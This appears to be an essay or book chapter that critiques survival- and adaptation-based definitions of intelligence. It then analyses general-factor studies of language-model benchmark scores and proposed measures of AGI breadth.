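1. Natural selection favoured intelligence because it helped our ancestors to survive.
2. A trait is whatever natural selection favoured it for.
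3. So intelligence is a tool for survival, and the right measure of it is how well an individual or group succeeds in its own environment.

Evidence from animals and fossils gives some support to the claim that intelligence helped our ancestors survive, if "survive" includes getting food and having offspring. The claim that a trait is whatever selection favoured it for is philosophical, and most of the argument depends on it.

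### Definitions built on survival and adaptation

The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee defines intelligence as life's ability "to solve complex problems in a variety of environments for its self-replication", according to The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), a review of his book *Birth of Intelligence*. He would compare two species by asking which of them replicates itself by solving harder problems in a wider range of environments. A plant that turns towards the light solves a problem with a response fixed by its genes. An animal with a brain can also learn, so its behaviour can improve within its lifetime.

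Robert Sternberg's recent work is closer to biology than his triarchic theory was. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), he notes that almost all definitions of intelligence mention adaptation to the environment, and he thinks psychologists should take this seriously. He calls intelligence that serves biological adaptation "adaptive intelligence" and argues that nobody has shown that IQ tests measure it. In the Superman story, the people of Krypton ignore a scientist's warning that their planet is about to explode, and almost all of them die. Sternberg doesn't think high IQ scores would make ignoring the warning intelligent. He also describes Yup'ik children in Alaska who can drive a dog sled many miles across frozen tundra with no obvious landmarks, a trip that would kill most of their teachers.

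In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", without mentioning survival. A doctor in an emergency, for instance, has to act before the test results arrive and without time to consider every possible illness. Chen reports a survey in which 56% of experts agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the eight others.

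Klotz holds that when we call a system intelligent, we judge how it handles a particular situation rather than describe a capacity it has in every situation. He calls this a "thick evaluation", a philosophical term for a judgement that describes and evaluates at once, as when we call someone brave. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly favours treating intelligence as "value-laden cognitive performance". Klotz doesn't equate intelligence with survival, but he agrees that we can assess intelligence only relative to an environment.

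*Extended Intelligence* (2022) takes this idea further. It argues that intelligence belongs to an agent in a context, not to the agent alone, so it is specific to particular tasks and can't be put on a single scale. Success does depend on context, but this doesn't rule out generality. Whether a key opens a door depends on the lock too, yet a master key opens every door in the building. Sternberg himself thinks that some mental processes are the same in all cultures, such as recognising a problem, choosing a strategy and checking whether it worked. He thinks cultures differ in how people use these processes and in which tests can measure them.

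### What a trait is for

The word "function" has two main senses in biology. A trait's evolved function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors, so pumping is the evolved function. Philosophers who defend this account, such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, point out that it explains how a trait can malfunction. A malformed heart that can't pump is still a heart, and we can say it ought to pump because earlier hearts did.

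A trait's causal role is what it contributes now to some larger system. Robert Cummins defended this sense of "function" in 1975. William Harvey worked out in the 17th century that the heart drives blood around the body, and he didn't need to know about natural selection to do it. A trait can have many causal roles, depending on what we want to explain. Intelligence has different roles in finding food, doing physics and committing bank fraud.

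A trait's current role often differs from the one it evolved for, because old traits acquire new uses. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" in 1982 for a useful feature that selection did not originally shape for its present use. Many dinosaurs that couldn't fly had feathers, perhaps for warmth or display, and birds later used feathers for flight. An animal can also find a new use for an ability within its own lifetime. *Fighting human hubris* (Hoffmann, 2023) describes captive octopuses that squirt water at bright aquarium lights to put them out, although their wild ancestors never had to deal with electric lights.

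The survival argument works only if intelligence evolved for survival and this function determines what intelligence is and how we should measure it. Function may define hearts in this way, since we seem to classify organs partly by what they are for, but it doesn't define speed. Cheetahs presumably evolved to run fast because it helped them catch prey, but we measure their speed in kilometres per hour, and a cheetah that chases a toy around a zoo can be as fast as one that catches a gazelle. Intelligence seems to be more like speed, since researchers can measure it separately from survival, as they did with the striped mice.

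The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning struck a swamp and produced an exact physical copy of him. The copy would have no ancestors, so no part of it would have an evolved function. But it would solve every puzzle Davidson could solve. Someone could still insist that it had no intelligence, but they would then be using the word to describe the creature's history rather than what it could do.

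Even if an evolved function did define intelligence, "survival" would be too vague a description of that function. The heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen and so keeps the animal alive and able to breed. Kidneys, claws and the immune system also keep the animal alive, but only the heart pumps blood. The distinctive function of intelligence is presumably something like working out what to do, and the obvious way to measure that is to see how well someone works things out.

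The argument also moves from past environments, which determine a trait's evolved function, to the present one, which determines what succeeds now. A taste for sugar helped people get enough calories when sweet food was scarce, and it contributes to diabetes where sweet food is cheap, though its evolved function hasn't changed. So even a complete history of why intelligence evolved wouldn't show that success in a modern city is the right measure of it.

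### A mathematician who died at 20

In May 1832 the French mathematician Évariste Galois spent the night before a duel summarising his discoveries for a friend. He had worked out how to tell which polynomial equations we can solve using only arithmetic and roots. His opponent shot him, and he died at 20 without children. His mathematics did not help him survive. If we measured intelligence by survival or offspring, Galois would rank below almost all his neighbours.

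A defender of the survival view can reply that selection favoured the capacity, not every use of it. Galois could do algebra because brains like his had helped earlier people plan hunts, make tools or deal with one another. Pianists likewise use hands that evolved for other purposes. One person's useless or fatal pursuit is very little evidence about why a capacity exists.

This is a good reply about origins, but with it the defender gives up the proposed measure. The defender now accepts that Galois had a great deal of the capacity, and the evidence is his mathematics. So we can use problems that have nothing to do with survival to judge how much of the capacity someone has.

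The reply also leaves open which capacity selection favoured. If selection favoured a set of abilities for particular jobs, such as tracking animals, then our ability to do algebra is a surprising by-product. It is less surprising if selection favoured an ability to work out unfamiliar problems, since algebra is one of them.

### What selection favours and what people want

The survival view doesn't imply that people are selfish underneath, because the reason a motive evolved can differ from what the motive aims at. Parents who get up at night to comfort a crying baby usually want the baby to feel better. Parental love probably evolved because it helped children survive and pass on their parents' genes, but that doesn't make it a disguised wish to spread genes, which most people who have ever loved a child had never heard of. Hamilton's rule explains how selection can favour helping relatives,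 and a gene can lead people to help by making them sincerely want to.

People's desires can also conflict with what selection favoured. Couples who use contraception satisfy sexual desire while preventing the reproduction for which it presumably evolved. The Next Web cites addiction as an example of a brain pursuing rewards that don't help its genes spread. Lee answers that evolution would eliminate brains whose choices stopped their genes from replicating. But selection works on average effects over many generations, so some people can still become celibate monks or adopt unrelated children.

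If intelligence is partly skill at achieving aims, we should judge a person's plan by what the person was trying to do. Chen objects that a definition based on adaptation can't explain why we sometimes regard self-sacrifice as intelligent. Someone who works out how to lead a gunman away from a school, knowing they will probably die, may be thinking extremely well.

### Specialised mechanisms and new problems

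Some critics argue that human intelligence can't be general because evolution equips minds to solve particular problems. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have done much to support the idea of a specialised mind. They think it contains many mechanisms, each shaped by a problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as detecting cheats.

Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Most people choose A, or A and 3. The correct answer is A and 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule.

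Only about 10–20% of people get this right, according to the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman in *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* (Scientific American). More than 75% solve it when the same logic is set in a realistic situation. For instance, people easily see whom to check when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Cosmides attributes the improvement to a mechanism for noticing people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

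However, Cosmides and Tooby don't deny that people have a broad ability. Kanazawa (2004), in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, quotes their distinction between "dedicated intelligence", which solves a fixed set of problems, and "improvisational intelligence", which finds solutions to new ones. They suggest that improvisational intelligence arises from combining many specialised mechanisms. For example, imagining a situation might activate a mechanism that normally responds only to the real thing. Kanazawa objects that they don't explain how the mechanisms combine.

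Kanazawa proposes that general intelligence is itself a mechanism specialised for solving new problems. He thinks our ancestors seldom needed to reason, because most of their problems were familiar. They didn't have to work out what to eat, for instance, since they could eat whatever tasted good. But occasionally lightning started a fire near the camp, a severe drought destroyed the usual foods, or a flood cut someone off from the group. People who could reason were more likely to survive these events. He believes that general intelligence has become so important because almost everything around us, apart from other people, is new in evolutionary terms.

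He therefore predicts that people with high g will do better at evolutionarily new problems but have no advantage at old ones, such as choosing a mate or detecting cheats. Kaufman and his colleagues tested this in a study published in 2011. They gave people 70 reasoning problems of three kinds:

- arbitrary rules, such as "If the soda is diet, then it has to be in a purple container"
- rules about avoiding danger, such as wearing a wetsuit to surf in cold water
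- rules about exchanging goods or services.

As Cosmides and Tooby would expect, people found the problems about danger and exchange easier. But people with higher g were more accurate on all three kinds of problem, contrary to Kanazawa's prediction. He could reply that testing rules on a computer is a new kind of task even if the rules concern cheating. That is fair, but it would make his prediction very hard to test in a laboratory. The simplest interpretation is that specialised and general processes can both help with the same problem.

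Kanazawa's own examples also weaken his theory. In a footnote, he says that if a new problem kept recurring, humans would eventually evolve a specialised mechanism for solving it. But his examples of new problems include fires, droughts and floods, which have recurred throughout human evolution. If he means that each drought calls for a different solution, then general reasoning can be useful for familiar kinds of problem too. He also describes the period in which humans evolved as extraordinarily stable, although it included repeated ice ages.

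Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan made a different objection in 2006. They argued that g describes differences between people, whereas an adaptation is something an individual has, so g can't be an adaptation. Kanazawa's theory may still explain breadth, but he is wrong to treat breadth and psychometric g as the same thing.

Even if intelligence evolved for particular problems, that is weak evidence that it isn't general, because a mechanism with a specific purpose can still work on an enormous range of cases. The immune system evolved to fight infections, but early in the 20th century Karl Landsteiner showed that animals can also make antibodies against synthetic chemicals their ancestors could never have encountered. The immune system can do this because it makes a huge variety of antibodies and multiplies those that fit.

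### When a broad ability is worth its cost

Kaufman doubts that rare events could have produced general intelligence, because each affects too few people to exert steady selection. But many kinds of rare event can together affect enough people. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare problem, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising in a person's life, and solving one allows the person to have one more child. A special mechanism for one of these problems adds only 0.001 children on average, so selection won't favour it if the energy it uses means 0.01 fewer children. But the average person meets one of the 1,000 problems. A general method that solved half of them would add 0.5 children on average, so selection could favour it even if it meant 0.4 fewer children in other ways.

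Kaufman similarly suggests that selection favoured general reasoning because it helped in complex and unpredictable situations, including familiar ones such as life in a large group. He accepts that someone could call these situations a single domain, though a very broad one.

Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a related idea in 1996, the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment. Complexity here means variety, so an environment is complex if it can be in many different states that matter to the organism.

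A small model shows when it pays to respond to variety. Suppose that every season is either wet or dry, and an insect gains 1 unit if its behaviour suits the season and nothing if it doesn't. An inflexible insect always behaves as if the season were wet. If a fraction p of seasons are wet, it gains p on average. A flexible insect uses a cue, such as humidity, that is right with probability q, and the equipment for this costs c per season. Being flexible is better than always behaving as if it were wet when

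q − c > p

Suppose the cue is right 85% of the time and the equipment for using it reduces the insect's gain by 0.05, so the flexible insect gains 0.80 on average. If 60% of seasons are wet, the flexible insect does better than the inflexible one, which gains only 0.60. If 90% are wet, the inflexible insect gains 0.90 and does better. If the cue were right only half the time, the flexible insect would do worse in both places. So a varied environment favours flexibility only if it also provides useful information.

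An insect that faces only wet and dry seasons needs a way to switch between two responses, not general intelligence. The thesis implies a broad ability only where conditions vary in many ways and something learned in one situation helps in others. Klotz cites Godfrey-Smith in arguing that general intelligence is a specialised response to certain environments and a waste of energy in stable ones. That may be right, but an ability that is useful only in certain environments can still apply to many kinds of problem.

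Octopuses may be an example of an environment favouring flexibility. Their ancestors lost their shells, which gave them more freedom of movement but exposed them to predators. Hoffmann suggests that they then needed to be more adaptable. Some octopuses now carry coconut shell halves and assemble them into a shelter when they need one. This account is plausible, but it covers only one group of animals and does not test the thesis.

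### Whether bacteria outrank people

If intelligence were simply success at surviving, bacteria would be more intelligent than people. They have existed for billions of years, and Klotz cites an estimate that they contain about 70 gigatonnes of carbon, far more than all animals combined. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can survive a vacuum, extreme dryness and radiation that would destroy almost any other cell. Chen's other examples are viruses that infect several species and tardigrades, tiny animals that withstand freezing and high pressure.

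The Next Web interprets Lee's definition as covering every species that has managed to reproduce, including bacteria and trees. A supporter of the survival view could accept that bacteria have some intelligence, which is an unusual claim but not an absurd one. It is much harder to accept that bacteria are more intelligent than we are.

Gignac and Szodorai (2024) say in *Defining intelligence* that adaptation may be too broad to define intelligence, because many different things can lead to it. Thick fur, a hard shell and fast breeding, for example, all help animals cope with their surroundings.

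Defining intelligence as successful adaptation would also stop it from explaining that success. If "intelligent" just meant "good at coping", the cognitive buffer hypothesis would be true by definition, and biologists wouldn't need to collect evidence for it. Chen concludes that adaptation is better understood as a result of intelligence than as intelligence itself.

### Repairing the definition

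Lee can still rank people above bacteria because he compares species by the complexity of the problems they solve and the range of environments in which they do so. But then the ranking depends on problem-solving, and self-replication determines only which things can be ranked. He also needs a measure of complexity that doesn't assume human problems are the hard ones. Bacteria as a group live in more kinds of environment than people do, including boiling springs and rock deep underground.

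Sternberg tries to solve this problem by broadening the meaning of adaptation. Besides changing to suit their environment, organisms can change the environment to suit themselves, or find a new one. Cockroaches have been around for about 300 million years, but they change their environment much less than people, who irrigate deserts and heat their houses. But cyanobacteria changed the whole atmosphere. To exclude them, Sternberg would have to count only changes that an organism made by working out what to do, and then the definition would again depend mainly on a mental ability.

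His definition also has odd consequences for people. He lists ways in which humans endanger themselves, including nuclear weapons, the overuse of antibiotics, and air pollution, which he links to about 4.2 million deaths a year. Sternberg argues that people who act in these ways lack adaptive intelligence, even if they act from greed or short-term thinking, because adaptive intelligence by definition requires behaviour that helps a species or its genes to survive. On this definition, we couldn't say how intelligent the discoverers of nuclear fission were until we knew whether humanity would survive nuclear weapons. We also couldn't ask, as Klotz does, whether intelligence endangers the species that has it, even though this is a meaningful question with an uncertain answer.

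Sternberg defends his focus on species by saying that evolutionary biologists pay little attention to individuals. This describes the field poorly, since Hamilton and Williams explained adaptations mainly by their benefits to individuals and genes. Sternberg also asks what intelligence is for, if not adaptation. It may well be for adaptation, but we don't have to measure a trait by how well it serves its purpose. For example, a cheetah's speed is for catching prey, but we don't measure that speed by how much prey the cheetah catches.

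A more promising fix is to count only success that comes from learning. *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) takes it as an axiom that a system that can't learn isn't intelligent. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang contrasts "instinctive" systems, which always respond to the same problem in the same way, with intelligent ones, whose responses change with experience. By this standard, a rat that learns its way through a maze is intelligent, but a bacterium that swims towards sugar by a fixed rule is not.

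With this repair, survival is no longer the measure of intelligence. A species that survives because of its armour isn't more intelligent for it, however long it lasts. According to Chen, Wang also thinks that adaptation is about effort more than outcome, so someone who makes the best use of poor information can be intelligent and still fail. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, recommends giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, because this is closer to how we use the word "intelligent" for animals and human experts. Neither view requires the learner to be alive.

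Requiring flexibility is slightly different from requiring learning, because a system can respond flexibly without learning. The insect that uses humidity to tell wet seasons from dry ones responds flexibly even if its genes fix both responses. Many bacteria also switch genes on and off as their food supply changes. So this repair has to require a great deal of flexibility, and anyone who adopts it accepts that the range of situations an organism can handle is what matters, which is close to breadth.

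Chen considers counting only adaptations that come from an individual's own beliefs and desires. This would exclude bacteria and purely instinctive migration, but researchers would have to find out what an octopus believes before they could judge its intelligence. Chen rejects this restriction because it makes the definition less exact and harder to test.

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's maximum capacity to achieve new goals by using perception and cognition, with no mention of adaptation. The goal might be escaping a flood or solving an equation. Someone who holds the survival view can accept this definition and add that natural selection produced the capacity because it helped our ancestors. But that claim is about the history of intelligence, and the definition would stay the same if the claim were false.

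## Benchmark scores of language models

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them to predict the next word in huge amounts of text by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters. The models can answer questions, write code and solve mathematics problems. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. One popular benchmark, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, describes it as essentially a test of general knowledge.

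Factor analysis needs only a table of each test-taker's score on each test, so researchers can treat models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, and look for a general factor as Spearman did with schoolboys. Like psychometric g, such a factor describes only differences between test-takers, so it can't reveal a weakness that every model shares.

### The first factor studies

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues, including Andrew Conway, who co-developed process overlap theory, published the first study of this kind. Kearns (2025) summarises their results in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Burnell's team analysed the scores of 29 language models on 34 tasks. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, and the team extracted three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The comprehension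 factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, measured in parameters. The three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, which the team attributed to the small sample.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, left after they removed redundant ones from an initial 3,862. They tried to group the benchmarks by the broad abilities that psychologists find in people, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that grouping didn't fit the data. A general factor and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge did fit. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for about 66% of the variance.

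According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Ilić and Gignac thought this factor reflected achievement more than intelligence. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Ilić and Gignac found that the benchmark scores fitted crystallised intelligence well and gave little evidence of fluid intelligence.

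More recent data show an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% in people.

### Why scores might rise together

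Models may look more unified than people partly because the models in a sample differ so much. If a psychologist tested people aged 4 to 40, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, because the four-year-olds would do badly at everything. A table of language models may similarly include small models from several years ago and large recent ones designed to improve on them.

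The training data may also contribute. Most models are trained on much the same internet text. If some have absorbed more of it than others, they will score higher on tests of law, medicine and history, even if nothing inside the model connects these subjects. This would be a version of Thomson's sampling theory in which facts take the place of bonds.

Developers also know which benchmarks their customers will look at. A company with a large budget can prepare its model for all of them, and one with a small budget may not be able to prepare for any, so the scores will correlate even if preparing for one test doesn't help with another. Some models were trained on text that included the benchmark questions. Companies may also release only models that did well in private testing, which would make the released models a biased sample.

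Another problem is that many of the models are modified versions of the same original, so they aren't independent. Counting each version separately would be like treating closely related monkey species as independent evidence, which is why Ilić and Gignac discarded so many models.

### Removing the effects of date and size

Researchers can check some of these explanations by removing the effect of a model's release date or size and seeing whether the remaining scores still correlate. If two benchmarks correlate at r with each other and each correlates at s with size, the correlation after controlling for size is

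(r − s²) / (1 − s²)

Suppose scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.64. If each correlates at 0.8 with model size, the correlation after controlling for size is zero, so size could explain the whole connection. If each correlates at only 0.6 with size, the correlation after controlling for size is 0.44, and something else must explain it.

Krakauer tested whether benchmark scores still correlate after removing the effect of date. He had 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. Date accounted for 47–72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After he removed its effect, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, and the first component accounted for 77% of the remaining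 variance.

So the general factor isn't just a result of newer models being better. But the remaining 77% could still largely reflect size, since companies often release a small and a large model on the same day. Krakauer could find parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models.

Kearns controlled for size but not date. He used 4,395 models and 19 kinds of problem from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. The correlations between the problem types averaged 0.64 before he removed the effect of size and 0.48 afterwards. If all the correlations were equal, this drop would reduce the first component's share of the variance from 66% to 51%. Size therefore explains part of the general factor but leaves a good deal of it unexplained.

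Kearns draws the stronger conclusion that the dominant factor in his benchmark data was an illusory proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor model, this factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. He then added size to the factor model and stretched the scale of the scores near the top and bottom, because a language model that already gets 95% right has little room to improve. After these changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

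His own results suggest instead that stretching the scale broke up the dominant factor, and that adding size to the model made little further difference. When he only stretched the scale, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with both changes. He also let the factors correlate, as Thurstone eventually did, so there may still be a general factor above them.

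Even if controlling for model size had removed every correlation, "illusory" would be the wrong word. If controlling for brain size removed all the correlations between people's test scores, psychologists would say they had found the cause of g. Similarly, a larger model may do better at many tasks because its size gives it a real general ability, in which case controlling for size would also control for that ability. The same problem arose with smoking in the Scottish mortality data.

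AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can change the suspected cause. A developer can train several models on the same text in the same way, varying only the number of parameters, and see which scores rise. If all the scores rose in proportion to their loadings on the general factor, that would be better evidence for a common cause than any of these factor analyses, though adding parameters might improve many separate skills at once.

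### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor became stronger and then weaker. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks within each:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

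He thinks the factor was strongest when every company improved its models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more text. Then companies began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. These models did especially well on hard mathematics and science.

The 64% figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional. With so few models, chance correlations are large enough that four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average. He also shuffled the scores thousands of times to test whether any second factor was stronger than chance would produce. He found none in the periods he could test, but the last period had too few models.

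The drop from 92% to 80% is better supported, though it too is based on few models, eight in the first period and seven in the next. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain the drop, because models within a period came out at nearly the same time. But the period with the stronger factor lasted 13 months, and the next lasted about six. Scores on one of his mathematics benchmarks were rising by 34 percentage points a year, so 13 months is long enough for newer models to outscore older ones on every benchmark.

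Correlations can also fall because models have nearly reached the maximum score. Suppose two benchmarks measure abilities with a true correlation of 0.9. Models' true scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds an error of 2 points. We can then expect an observed correlation of 0.87, by Spearman's reasoning about unreliable measurements. Now suppose almost every model gets close to full marks on one benchmark, so its true scores differ by only 1 point while the error stays the same. The observed correlation falls to 0.39, although the abilities are as closely related as before. Average scores in Krakauer's data rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, so nearing the maximum score could explain some of the drop.

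Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain some abilities at the expense of others. After he removed the first component from the scores on his five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24.

But the arithmetic would produce this result even without a trade-off. His five benchmarks have almost equal loadings, so removing the component is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The five remainders must then add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. If the remainders have equal variance, their correlations must average −1/4, which is almost exactly what he found.

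The pairs that still correlated positively after the subtraction are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science questions correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming tasks at 0.53. Each pair may reflect a broad ability below a general factor, like those in Carroll's hierarchy, though the evidence comes from only 19 models.

### One model with several scores

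A factor analysis treats a model's score on a benchmark as a single number, but the number can depend heavily on how researchers give the test. Haznitrama and colleagues showed this with three tests that psychologists use on people:

- Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion test
- a search for tokens hidden in boxes, in which opening a box that can't contain a token lowers the score
- a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning.

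Researchers tested ten language models released in 2025. On the box task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures and 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information about the boxes. On a written version of Raven's matrices, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% right when it could choose from eight answers and 39% when it had to write its own. GPT-5 got 54% right when choosing and 61% when writing its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy picture version of the box task, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical attempts.

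The software around a model can matter for the same reason. Krakauer points out that many models now use search engines and run code, while his benchmarks test them without such tools. He compares this to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. If a model solves a problem only when it can run code, we can credit the model alone or the model with its tools, and the choice may change the rankings.

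Haznitrama and colleagues also found that models can have one ability and lack another that usually goes with it in people. The 11 people who tried the box task mostly had trouble remembering where they had looked, and scored 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, and several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Most people who can follow a written list of boxes can also follow a picture of them, so a test designer familiar only with people might not think to test the two separately.

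Combined scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. This suggests that the strong factor in standard benchmarks partly reflects which tests people chose to include. However, with no more than ten models, the true correlation for the picture version could be as high as 0.6, and newer models may not have the same trouble with pictures.

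### Averaging ten abilities

Since a strong general factor doesn't show how much a model can do, some researchers try to measure breadth directly. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Kevin McGrew, proposed defining AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, including mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, and tested models on each. An AI that matched the educated adult on all ten would score 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%.

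The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got 100% for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both GPT-5 and GPT-4 got 0% for storing new long-term memories. A factor analysis of these two models would not reveal this weakness, because they share it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for serious weaknesses. He prefers a family of averages that can penalise uneven scores:

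Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which lets strengths compensate even less. A system that scores 90 and 10 on two abilities gets 50, 30 and 18 from these three averages. A system that scores 50 on both gets 50 from all three.

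Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. He argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest one can limit the whole system. This is plausible for many tasks. For example, an assistant who forgot every conversation overnight would be hard to employ on a long project, even if they were good at mathematics.

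But the correction is very sensitive to scores near zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its ordinary average would have risen by a tenth of a point, but its corrected score would have jumped from 24% to about 36%. The corrected score also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but it scored zero on one of the five skills within that ability, so their geometric mean, weighted for importance, is only 19%.

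The correction also gives strange results for people. A deaf adult who scored 0% for hearing and 100% for the other nine abilities would have an ordinary average of 90% and a corrected score of about 38%. Few people would conclude that this adult lacked general intelligence. Whether a weakness matters depends on whether the person or machine can find another way to do the task, and no formula that uses only the ten scores can account for this.

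Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's results at the time on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of the puzzles that grew out of Chollet's proposal, were closer to 24% than to 58%. The best version scored about 18%. This is weak support, since the designers could have raised or lowered the scores by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

Hendrycks and colleagues' list may leave out abilities that nearly all people have and machines lack, because psychologists developed it by studying how people differ. Kearns warns against applying human categories to language models, and Ilić and Gignac couldn't make such categories fit. The list can still be useful, because a definition of human-level ability can describe what people do even if machines' abilities fall into different groups. But the total is more like the consumer price index than a measurement of one thing. Federiakin argues more generally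 that nobody can prove that a benchmark's questions, however many, represent all of a skill, because a skill like mathematical reasoning can appear in endlessly many situations.

### Measuring breadth without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend measuring the generality of AI systems instead of their intelligence. Generality is close to what we have called breadth. They separate three assumptions behind many AI tests: generality, that a system should do well on many tasks; stability, that a fixed set of tasks is enough to judge it; and realism, that a real property called intelligence explains its success. They keep only generality, which they define as a system's expected performance over a range of tasks, each weighted by how likely it is to come up.

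They illustrate this with engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises average performance across all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. A third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands.

The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden ability, but it doesn't rule one out, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the third engineer fails. If the three sports made incompatible demands, the first engineer would have trouble too. If they all rewarded balance and quick reactions, the third engineer might have the best method.

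Their definition also requires someone to choose the tasks and how much weight to give each. Dhar and colleagues want a diverse and representative sample, which users can update as their needs change. This makes sense for a company choosing a model for known kinds of work. But two companies with different work could reasonably rank the same models in opposite orders, which is the problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised about putting intelligence on one scale.

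Dhar and colleagues add a second measure that accounts for task difficulty, because an average score can hide important differences. For example, out of ten tasks numbered from easiest to hardest, one system might solve tasks 1 to 5 and another 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Both solve half, but the first is more predictable because it solves every task up to a certain difficulty. The measure takes the average difficulty of the tasks a system solves, adds up the squared distances of those tasks from that average, and divides 1 by the square root of the total. The first system gets 1/√10, or 0.32, and the second gets 1/√40, or 0.16.

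This measure is useful, but only for comparing systems that solve about the same number of tasks. A system that solved only tasks 1 and 2 would score 1.41, more than four times as much as the system that solved the first five.

It also requires an agreed order of difficulty, which people and models don't always share. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tests were hard for people and for models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found roughly the same versions hard as people did, but for the other eight models the pattern was unrelated to the human one or even reversed. If we ordered the tasks by what people find hard, those eight models would solve a scattered selection and look specialised, while people would look specialised if we ordered the tasks by what those models find hard.

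## Whether machine information processing is intelligence in the same sense

Benchmark scores can show which tasks a language model does well, but some critics think no score could show that it is intelligent in the way an animal is. Deery argues as follows:

1. Survival needs are what most fundamentally shape the intelligence of a natural species, and they are also the proper measure of it.
2. Evolution did not shape AI systems, so engineers would have to supply an equivalent, either by representing it explicitly or by replicating it.
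3. Engineers cannot currently do this with any of the main approaches to AI.
4. So they cannot currently develop systems that are intelligent in anything like the way that animals are.

He supports the third step by saying that it is unclear how anyone would do it, which shows at most that nobody has a method yet.

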